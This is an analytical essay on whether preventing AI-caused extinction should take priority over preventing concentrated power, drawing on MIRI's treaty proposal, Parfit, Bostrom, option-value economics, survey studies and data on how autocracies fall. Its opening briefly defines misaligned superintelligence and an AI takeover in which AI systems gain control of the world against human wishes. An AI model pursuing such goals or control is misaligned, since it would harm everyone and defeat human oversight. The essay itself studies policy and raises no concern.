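# Extinction, Concentrated Power and Irreversibility: Which AI Risk Should Come First?

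## The charge that AI safety concentrates power, and the reply from irreversibility

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, and much of it now concerns law and diplomacy as well as engineering. Some of its researchers and campaigners want governments to license the largest AI projects, while others want a treaty that stops those projects for years or decades. They most fear that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and that everyone may die as a result. Critics answer that any authority strong enough to stop such machines would itself be dangerous.

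The fear starts from *misalignment*, which is when an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out in very capable systems, as the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, though many writers, including Bengio, exclude physical work. *Superintelligence* is AI far smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A misaligned superintelligence might cause an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. It might also cause *human extinction*, meaning the death of every human being, whether or not AI or other intelligent life survives.

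The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, has worked out one detailed answer to how much power it would take to prevent this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research covers four geopolitical responses to advanced AI. Its researchers find that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, which is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that might do this. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover training on a scale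 that companies had already reached by 2025. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would also prohibit some kinds of AI research, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

Critics of such plans argue that whoever receives these powers, whether a government, a company or an international body, may never give them back. They fear *concentration of power*, which means control over a state or the world by a person or small group who escape effective checks. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that the industry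 leaders among them had proposed regulations that "would further cement their power". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries more about states. In a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he notes that a national regulator can permit or forbid AI without owning any, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. But there is no neutral authority over rival powers, so the power to permit advanced AI and the power to use it tend to end up in the same hands, especially if one country enforces the rules through military supremacy. Some opponents of a pause go further and expect that a lasting worldwide ban would require a worldwide police state.

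### The reply in four steps

One way to answer the charge is to grant it. Suppose the restrictions do concentrate power. Dictators die and empires break up, a defender may say, whereas an extinct species stays extinct. Set out as an argument, the reply runs:

1. Extinction is permanent.
2. People can in principle undo a concentration of power.
3. Other things equal, a society should first prevent the outcome that nobody can undo.
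4. So preventing extinction takes priority over preventing a concentration of power.

The contrast between the first two premises is the *irreversibility asymmetry*. It is appealing because people who live under a tyrant can still hide books, organise, emigrate or wait, and their grandchildren may see the regime fall, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do any of this.

The conclusion is ambiguous, though. On a strong version, preventing extinction always comes first, however much liberty is lost. On a weak version, irreversibility is one consideration, along with how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be while it lasted, and how much a given policy would change the odds. A hypothetical treaty might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million and raise the chance of a century of world dictatorship by one in five. Anyone who holds the strong version would have to sign it, but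 someone who holds the weak version could consistently refuse.

Premise 3 supports only the weak version, because it includes the condition "other things equal". Two risks that differ in permanence will nearly always differ in probability and severity too. A defender of the strong version has to remove that condition and argue that no difference in probability, however large, could justify putting liberty first. This is a much stronger claim than that permanent losses deserve extra care.

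Premise 2 also has a gap, because people may be able in principle to undo something without being likely to do so. A governor might pardon a prisoner serving a life sentence, but that possibility doesn't make the sentence a minor matter. The relevant measure is *recoverability*, which covers both the chance that a bad state of affairs later ends and how much of the loss people then make good. If a regime falls after sixty years, its fall does not bring back the people it killed or return those years to the people who lived through them.

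On the modest reading, premise 2 is close to a truism, and it gives the conclusion little support, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape is worth not much more than none. The ambitious reading would support the conclusion much more strongly, but it is a prediction, and the evidence for it has to come from history and from how AI might affect the usual ways of removing a ruler. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that a concentration of power built on AI would "probably be hard to reverse".

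### What safety advocates say

The people who supposedly rely on this argument rarely state it this clearly. Scher and colleagues come closest. They list the dangers of people using AI as a tool: economic upheaval, war, biological weapons, and surveillance and propaganda that may enable "extreme concentrations of power". They write that these could be unprecedented catastrophes, but that "humanity can probably survive them". They then describe AI systems that could permanently disempower humanity as "a greater and more irreversible risk".

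Those two sentences contain most of the argument, and "probably" even puts them on the ambitious side of premise 2. But a population can survive under a dictatorship indefinitely, so the passage supports the claim that people would still exist and leaves open whether they would ever be free.

Later, the same paper answers the objection that its treaty would enable authoritarianism. It does not use the irreversibility reply, though one would expect it here. It concedes that officials could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but responds that "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk". Without a treaty, it argues, a private company will probably build superintelligence. If that superintelligence is controllable, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it, with little to prevent permanent authoritarian lock-in. (*Lock-in* is an event after which some important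 feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change.) So the paper that comes closest to stating the asymmetry also holds that concentrated power might become permanent. It defends the treaty as the smaller threat to liberty, which is a claim about where power would end up and does not depend on any premise about recovery. *Keep The Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, similarly argues that AGI itself would probably concentrate vast power in a few hands, and that this is one more reason not to build it.

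Bengio argues that the United States and China both have reason to invest in AI safety, because both lose everything if everyone dies. In his best-known line on the subject, he writes that if humanity loses out to an uncontrolled superintelligence, "it won't matter what kind of political system one prefers". He is addressing readers who want the West to race ahead for fear of Chinese dominance, and he shares much of their fear. He thinks democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and he warns that AGI could help autocrats stay in power or even bring about an autocratic world government. His line about political systems looks like a plain statement of the reply from irreversibility, but he never says in the essay that people could later undo such a government. One could accept his argument and still think a permanent autocracy just as bad as extinction. He himself mentions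 "the risk of all dying or losing our freedom and democracy" without ranking the two.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are more willing than most to accept heavy enforcement. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war, "saving the human race ought to qualify". The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same supplement, describes the danger as "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The second half of that phrase comes close to premise 1, but their case rests mainly on probability. They imagine a national leader who sees a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and they allow that a reckless leader might take that gamble.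 They reply that the real odds are nothing like this, and that building superintelligence with present knowledge would be "global suicide". MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively. For someone who believes that, irreversibility hardly matters to the decision, because on almost any view the near-certain death of everyone alive outweighs a risk of tyranny, even one that would last forever.

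Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable, so their argument does not depend on the higher estimate. They note that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. But this argument also rests on the probability and size of the loss.

The reply is even rarer among campaigners. The volunteer movement PauseAI calls in its *FAQ* for a ban on more powerful general AI systems until developers can make them provably safe and the systems are "under democratic control". This makes accountability, like safety, a condition of ending the pause. On another page, about how a pause might backfire, PauseAI answers the charge by saying it does not propose putting all AI development into one organisation, which it acknowledges would create "a single point of failure".

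A critic could fairly respond that people often act on a ranking they never write down. Carlsmith, an insider who favours restraint, gives that suspicion some support. He thinks some people who discuss AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that slowing down could let authoritarian states gain a lasting advantage. He lists possible reasons. These people may think that even a permanent dictatorship would matter far less than everyone dying, or they may doubt that anyone will be able to control a superintelligence, in which case no human tyrant would get to use one. He names nobody and offers these only as candidate explanations, so the remark is an informed impression. He himself thinks that concerns about permanent authoritarianism cannot be "safely ignored or fully deprioritized".

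The attitude Carlsmith describes also differs from the irreversibility argument. Someone who doubts that permanent authoritarianism compares with extinction already supposes that it is permanent, and still judges it less bad. That judgement might be correct, but it would have to be defended on ethical grounds, without premise 2.

### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

The field's definition of *existential catastrophe* poses a difficulty for premise 2. The term covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, his book on such risks, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides these catastrophes into three kinds: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia. He describes the last as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave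 an example of each of the last two: a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and enslaves the population.

If people could always recover from tyranny, no tyranny could belong to Ord's third category. So anyone who accepts his division has already given up premise 2 as a universal claim. They can still make the narrower claim that people could recover from all but a few extreme concentrations of power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes roughly this position. It expects that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would end eventually, and adds that a truly perpetual one "could be as bad as (or possibly even worse than) outright extinction".

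Ord's test for the third category is looser than "unrecoverable" suggests. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he says a dystopia qualifies if it is a turning point that closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if people could escape it and it doesn't last for millions of years. When such a regime ends, people are much more likely than before to fall into extinction or collapse rather than flourish. Ord calls a regime that ends and leaves every prospect open a dark age, not an existential catastrophe. So a tyranny could fall, in line with premise 2, and still have done the kind of permanent damage that makes extinction so bad.

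Some of this depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined, which is disputed. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys four broad approaches, the first of which defines the term by human extinction alone. Under that definition, a thousand-year dictatorship with a healthy population would not qualify. But the definition doesn't change how long the dictatorship would last or how bad it would be to live under, so it cannot settle which danger deserves priority.

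Ord told Fitch that permanence is so troubling because humanity has mostly learned by trial and error, and an existential catastrophe allows no second try. That reasoning applies to a world in chains as much as to extinction. He then raised a worry about his own position. If institutions take to heart the idea that humanity must never fail even once, they may "protectively overreach" and so diminish humanity's potential in another way without anyone noticing. This worry, from one of the best-known defenders of putting existential risk first, is very nearly the charge that the irreversibility reply is supposed to answer.

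A defender of the reply therefore still has to explain why permanence matters beyond making a loss larger. If the answer is that survivors can learn and try again, the defender also has to show how often people have freed themselves from concentrated power, and whether the same routes would stay open against a ruler with AI soldiers and AI police. A permanent tyranny would be as irreversible as extinction, so choosing between them would depend on which is worse and which is more likely. It is also unclear whether an AI takeover that leaves people alive belongs with extinction or with tyranny, and whether a halt would concentrate more power than the race it replaced.

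## Why an outcome that cannot be undone might deserve priority

Premise 3 of the reply was that, other things equal, a society should first prevent the outcome that nobody can undo. Philosophers developed one defence of this premise, which is that a permanent loss tends to be enormous because it lasts as long as the good thing would have lasted. Economists developed another, which is that people who hold off from an irreversible step can still take it later, when they know more, but can't undo it once they have taken it. The two defences don't always lead to the same policies.

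### The size of the loss

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, and nearly all of civilisation's possible history could still lie ahead of them.

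Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret losing the happiness future people might have had. Others see little value in a sum of happiness and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. So the comparison doesn't rest on a single moral theory, but it does assume that the survivors recover and that their descendants' future is worth having. If those descendants lived forever under a brutal regime, there might be little happiness and no progress towards justice, and both groups would have much less reason to prefer survival to extinction.

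*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates what is lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now will probably shift the date of settlement by years or decades. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, one percent of it is 10 million years, so raising the chance of ever settling the supercluster by one percentage point would make up for a delay of about 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million". He told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

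In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom stated a rule of thumb he calls *Maxipok*. On this rule, anyone acting out of impersonal concern for the good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi criticise the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) for overlooking ways to improve the long-term future other than preventing catastrophe.

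Maxipok supports the reply from irreversibility only if premise 2 is true and people will recover from the tyranny, which Maxipok does not establish. Existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny as well as extinction, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It does put preventing extinction ahead of preventing a tyranny that people later escape with their prospects intact, because sixty bad years are almost nothing compared with the loss of a billion.

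The sums also depend on how long humanity is likely to survive. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics* that a species which escapes one disaster still faces all the others. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. That is four centuries at 20 percent, which is close to some well-known estimates for the present century, and 99 at 1 percent. Losing either would be terrible, but both are far shorter than a billion years. Bostrom's defenders can answer that the danger is high now and will soon fall permanently to a very low level. That would restore the huge numbers, but the prediction needs its own evidence.

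In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) considered the related worry that people's influence on the world may fade too quickly for the far future to guide their choices. He built two simple models of this fading and found that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind betting on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. But on some plausible assumptions about the world, the case depends heavily on those tiny probabilities.

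### Option value

The economists' defence doesn't depend on huge numbers. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the best-known version in 1974, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). In their example, the authorities must decide whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, but they don't yet know how much either use will be worth. Loggers can still cut down a preserved forest next year, but nobody can restore a felled one on any useful timescale. Arrow and Fisher concluded that it is worth paying something to wait for more information.

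Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, came to a similar conclusion about a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. Economists call the extra value a choice has because it keeps other choices open its *option value*, or sometimes its *quasi-option value*.

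A small example shows where this value comes from. A government can approve a new technology now or wait for one period. The technology is equally likely to turn out well, for a gain of 10, or badly, for a loss of 6, and nobody can reverse the approval. Approving now is worth, on average:

½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2

A government that considers only "now" and "never" will approve, because 2 is better than nothing. But suppose that waiting costs 1 and reveals how the technology would turn out. The government then approves it only if the news is good:

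½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting at once. The information alone adds 3 to the average value, so the government should accept any delay that reduces that value by less than 3.

Now suppose the government could notice a bad result and put everything right, so that a mistake led to a total loss of only 1. Approving at once would then average 4.5, which is better than waiting. The two versions have the same uncertainty and differ only in whether the government can correct its mistake. This comparison is the clearest support for premise 3, because it shows why it makes sense to experiment when errors are easy to fix but go slowly when they are permanent.

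Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something from it, though. If it learns nothing, it loses 1 to the delay and then faces the same gamble, which leaves it with an average of 1. If it gets an imperfect forecast, waiting is better than acting only if the forecast is right more than three-quarters of the time. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accordingly includes the chance to gather new information with uncertainty and irreversibility as conditions of option value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

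The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, but people may be able to discover the faults of some technologies only by building them. If engineers had to build small versions to find out how the large ones would fail, a complete halt would stop most of the learning. Limited development might then keep more options open than a ban.

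The government must also be able to act on what it learns. Suppose a rival introduces the technology during the delay with probability k, and everyone has to live with the result. Waiting is then worth 4 − 3k, so the government does better to approve at once if k is above two-thirds. A country that holds back alone may therefore gain little by waiting, while a coalition that includes all the likely rivals could gain a lot.

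Extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible outcome because it leaves nobody to learn or choose. Anyone who cares about option value therefore has a reason to fear it, even without believing in trillions of future lives.

### Precaution also closes doors

Sunstein largely accepts the economic argument. He thinks it can support what he calls an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators pay a premium to keep their choices open. But he also shows that the word "irreversible" is ambiguous. In a sense every decision is irreversible because time runs in one direction, so someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never spend it working. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but no sensible government takes special precautions against it. Sunstein says that irreversibility, as ordinarily understood, makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial one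 important.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposed separate principles for irreversible harms and catastrophic ones. A harm can be one without being the other. For example, a twenty-year dictatorship that kills millions is a catastrophe even if a good government follows it. Extinction is both, so it is easy to think it deserves priority because it is permanent, when the real reason is that eight billion people would die.

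Precautions can also be irreversible. Countries that burn less coal may build nuclear power stations, which bring lasting dangers, and nobody can recover the money already spent on new equipment. Sunstein writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Some people have used option value to argue for smaller cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, since a country that hasn't yet spent its money can still choose how to use it. Sunstein thought that the irreversible losses from climate change justified larger investments, but he reached that view by comparing the likely losses on each side, since both involved irreversibility.

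The same is true of a halt to AI or any other technology. Even a temporary halt does permanent harm, because patients may die of diseases that the technology would have cured. A permanent halt also removes every future that depends on the technology. In the example above, a government that bans the technology forever gets 0, less than the 2 it would get by approving it blindly. If the bad result were a loss of 1,000 instead of 6, the permanent ban would be far better than blind approval, but waiting to find out would still be worth 4, more than the ban.

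Bostrom's arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion. If reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, the loss from a fifty-year pause is negligible. But a permanent pause could forfeit nearly all of the future's value, and might itself count as an existential catastrophe. So people who accept either defence of premise 3 can consistently support a very long halt, though they should still want to know who could end it and how.

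According to Sunstein, environmentalists who call a loss irreversible may also mean that what was lost, such as a species, was unique and that no amount of money or other goods could replace it. This seems true of humanity as well, but Sunstein adds that being irreplaceable is not the same as being infinitely valuable, and that the idea doesn't determine how much precaution to take. The idea also applies to concentrated power, since a culture that a dictator destroys is irreplaceable too.

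### What most people think

Parfit guessed how most people would answer his question, and the psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, and those who did then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

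The main samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. The researchers also used the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups dedicated to reducing existential risk to recruit 71 people who considered reducing that risk the most important cause. Some participants read altered versions of the scenario. The table gives the percentage of each group who thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was the greater one, and so found extinction "uniquely bad".

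| Scenario | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Catastrophe kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
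| Catastrophe kills people, and humanity has a near-perfect future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit had guessed correctly. Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The altered scenarios support this, since more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when the researchers mentioned the future. The American result for sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit, so the researchers suggest that more people might agree with him if they thought harder about the question.

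In a study by Schubert and colleagues, telling people that survivors would enjoy a world without war, crime or sadness had the largest effect on how they judged extinction. Many participants evidently thought that the badness of extinction depends on how good the future would otherwise be. That view is reasonable, and it makes extinction harder to compare with tyranny, because the future under a tyranny may not be good at all. The study compared extinction only with mass death followed by possible recovery, so it doesn't show how people would rank extinction against a permanent dictatorship.

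The more recent *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people do not treat extinction as an overriding concern. About two-thirds of the American and Chinese participants considered extinction within the next century bad. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

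Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before it deserved to come first. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, while the median estimates of the risk itself were 5 and 15 percent. In another experiment, some participants first answered the same question about a danger to a single city of one million people. Their threshold for human extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among those who had not considered the city. But considering the city did not lead them to give extinction more priority over other issues. People's stated thresholds seem to have little to do with how they rank their concerns. A campaigner therefore cannot assume that the public already accepts premise 3 in the form that Parfit and Bostrom would give it, although none of this shows that Parfit was wrong.

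### People who never exist

The *person-affecting* view of ethics, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, also gives a reason to doubt that extinction is so much worse than near-extinction. If everybody died tomorrow, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so there would be nobody for whom missing out on life was a loss. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, gives the example of a third child whom Roberts could have had but never did. Even if that child would have been happy, it is hard to name anyone whom the decision wronged. The public seems undecided about whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

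If the objection is right, Parfit's comparison is reversed. In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99 percent ends 7.92 billion lives, and a war that kills everyone ends 80 million more. Measured only in deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars.

Bostrom agrees that the person-affecting view changes the conclusion. He estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people. He called this a large disaster, but one in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On these assumptions, preventing extinction would be "very important but not completely dominating". He added that technology might arrive soon enough to let some existing people live extremely long lives. They would then have far more to lose from extinction, but also from delay,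 since many of them would die of old age while they waited. Someone who counts only existing people would have to balance those two dangers, and could no longer treat a long halt as nearly harmless.

Parfit's own work contains one answer to the objection. Large policy choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people are born. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy that kills many people centuries later. Those people would never have existed under the safer policy, so if their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. Parfit was sure the policy was still morally objectionable, though he admitted he had not found the principle that explains why. Anyone who agrees must accept that an outcome can be bad without being worse for any particular person. But this doesn't fully establish his view of extinction,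 because one can object to a policy that kills people in the distant future without feeling a duty to make sure that anyone is alive then.

People who care about science, art and justice can give another answer. They can accept that extinction does not wrong people who will never exist and still think it terrible for all of those projects to end. Many ordinary people seem to feel this way. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons that participants in Coleman and colleagues' study endorsed most strongly.

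If the objection succeeds completely, extinction would still kill everyone alive, which is reason enough to work hard to prevent it. But its permanence would add much less, because nobody would exist afterwards to suffer from it. A defender of the reply could therefore no longer appeal to a billion years of lost history. A tyranny would have new victims in every generation, so on a version of the view that counts everyone who will actually exist, one that lasted long enough could be worse than extinction. A stricter theorist might reply that people born under the tyranny would not otherwise have existed, so it has not made them worse off unless their lives are not worth living.

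### Who keeps the options

The person-affecting objection is weaker against option value, because people alive today have an interest in keeping choices open for themselves and their children. But the same reasoning also counts against a ruler whom nobody can remove. In the example, the government gained from waiting because it could learn something and act on it. A ruler with effective censorship and police can prevent much of the learning and stop people from acting on what they do learn. Citizens might realise within a year that handing over power was a mistake and still be unable to correct it in their lifetimes. They would be in the same position as the government whose rival goes ahead regardless.

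A dictator might still have a change of heart, hold elections or restart a technology that an earlier government banned. Extinction rules out all of these, so even a very secure tyranny preserves a little more option value than extinction does. How much more depends on whether anyone besides the ruler will be able to use those options, and the fact that the subjects are still alive does not settle that.

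A body set up to halt dangerous AI protects people's options only if they can later end the halt and disband the body. Otherwise, setting it up is itself an irreversible step. That risk depends partly on how often people have taken power back from rulers who meant to keep it.

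## How concentrated power has ended in the past

Most modern autocracies have fallen within a few decades, but people who got rid of one often ended up with another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in independent countries with more than one million people. Only 54 of them were still in power in 2010.

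Broadly speaking, they count a government as autocratic if its leader came to power without a reasonably fair and competitive election, or won one and then restricted competition. They define a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy, so one regime can have several rulers. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and the regime continued. In Iran, the regime changed in 1979 when clerics replaced the Shah, but the country remained an autocracy.

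The distinction between a ruler, a regime and an unbroken run of autocracy matters for premise 2, the claim that people can undo a concentration of power. Individual dictators lasted about seven years on average before someone removed them. The median regime lasted 14 years, and a country's unbroken run of autocracy had a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure. About 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies also brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

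How a regime falls also seems to affect whether democracy follows. When coups, uprisings, rebels or foreign armies forced a regime out, democracy followed less than one time in five. When the regime lost an election or its own members changed the rules, democracy followed nearly three-quarters of the time. Geddes and her co-authors warn that they did not control for other differences, and countries whose rulers agree to leave may have had better prospects for democracy anyway. But force played a part in more than 80 percent of the falls of regimes whose rulers held power personally, without a strong party or a united army to constrain them. These rulers have reason to resist, since 69 percent of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power.

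### How often democracy comes back

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, measures democracy using the judgements of thousands of country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the index to find every period since 1900 in which a country's score fell by at least 0.1. It counts a decline as reversed if a rise of at least 0.1 began within five years of the decline ending.

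By 2022, 204 of these declines had ended, and 65 countries had reversed 98 of them (48 percent). Countries had reversed 32 of the 46 declines that had ended since the mid-1990s (about 70 percent). In 93 percent of all reversals, the country roughly regained or exceeded its earlier score.

These figures are encouraging, but a reversal need not involve democracy. More than half of the 98 began in countries that were already autocracies, and some of those countries only returned to their earlier level of autocracy. The 70 percent figure also leaves out 40 declines still under way in 2022. But the five-year limit excludes slower recoveries. Argentina's last military dictatorship, which ruled from 1976 to 1983, missed the limit by a year. Chile under Pinochet and the Philippines under Marcos count as failures to recover, although both countries later became democracies.

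Nord and Lindberg (2025), in *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, considered only the 99 declines between 1900 and 2023 that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in about 80 percent of them. In 46 percent of all 99, it broke down and then returned, on average within about five years of the start of the decline. Would-be autocrats who begin to weaken a democracy therefore usually succeed in ending it, but often fail to establish a lasting autocracy.

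Democratic recoveries have become much less durable. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) looked at countries that returned to democracy after an authoritarian period. Before 1994, 81.8 percent of these recoveries lasted, meaning the country kept its regained level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, only 10.5 percent have. The two recent successes were Mali and Malawi, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year. The test is demanding, because a country can fail it and still hold free elections, but the change is too large to dismiss.

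Bianchi and his co-authors think one reason is that defeated autocrats leave loyal judges and officials behind. In Poland, voters removed the Law and Justice party in 2023, but the constitutional court it had filled with its allies went on obstructing the new government's reforms. Another reason is that new leaders may want to keep the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema, whom a previous government had imprisoned on false treason charges, won the presidency in 2021 with a promise of democratic reform, but his government later prevented opposition parties from organising. A third reason is that polarisation and foreign propaganda have increased worldwide, and more citizens are willing to tolerate authoritarian rule.

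V-Dem's latest figures are consistent with this gloomier view. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18 at the end of 2025. In 2005, it was declining in 12 and improving in 27. Ten of the 18 were recovering from a recent decline. Guatemala had regained everything it lost, Poland was still below its 2015 level, and Zambia was sliding back into autocracy. Another 20 countries had recently gone from democratic progress to decline.

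### The ways out

The most abrupt way for a tyranny to end is defeat by a foreign power. Hitler promised a Thousand-Year Reich, and the Allies destroyed it after 12 years. Many of the countries that recovered democracy in the 1940s, such as the Netherlands, did so after the Allies freed them from German occupation. Foreign conquest has been much rarer since. Geddes and her co-authors identify three regimes that collapsed because of foreign occupation, in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, though in other cases foreign troops helped a domestic opposition. Ending a tyranny this way requires an outside power strong enough to win and willing to fight.

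Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan considered this in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter on whether a totalitarian government could last. In excerpts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to introduce markets. People were enormously better off, but the Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese party still rules. Caplan argues in the chapter that totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to keep power, and used the rest to try to remake human nature. A successor can therefore stop most of the killing without giving up control.

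It is unclear how much mortality shortens dictators' rule. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, who estimated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. This is plausible because most dictators lose power well before they would die of old age. But Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and the average gain could be small even if the gain for a few rulers like them were large. If one dictator in ten gained 40 years and the other nine gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years. Caplan regarded succession as the central weakness of totalitarian government, and that could be true of the most secure regimes even if it is false of dictatorships in general.

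A living ruler can fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying. In Tunisia, Zine Ben Ali fled in January 2011 after weeks of protests, and military and civilian leaders who had supported his government then worked together to move the country towards democracy. The gain was lost when President Saïed seized extra powers in 2021 and then held elections that most parties boycotted. Soldiers may also turn on a ruler to take power themselves. In Bolivia, the head of the army seized power from a civilian president in 1969, and two years later a former colonel backed by a right-wing military faction replaced the resulting junta. Defection is an effective way to remove a ruler, but the people best placed to defect already have weapons or high office and may not want to give power to anyone else.

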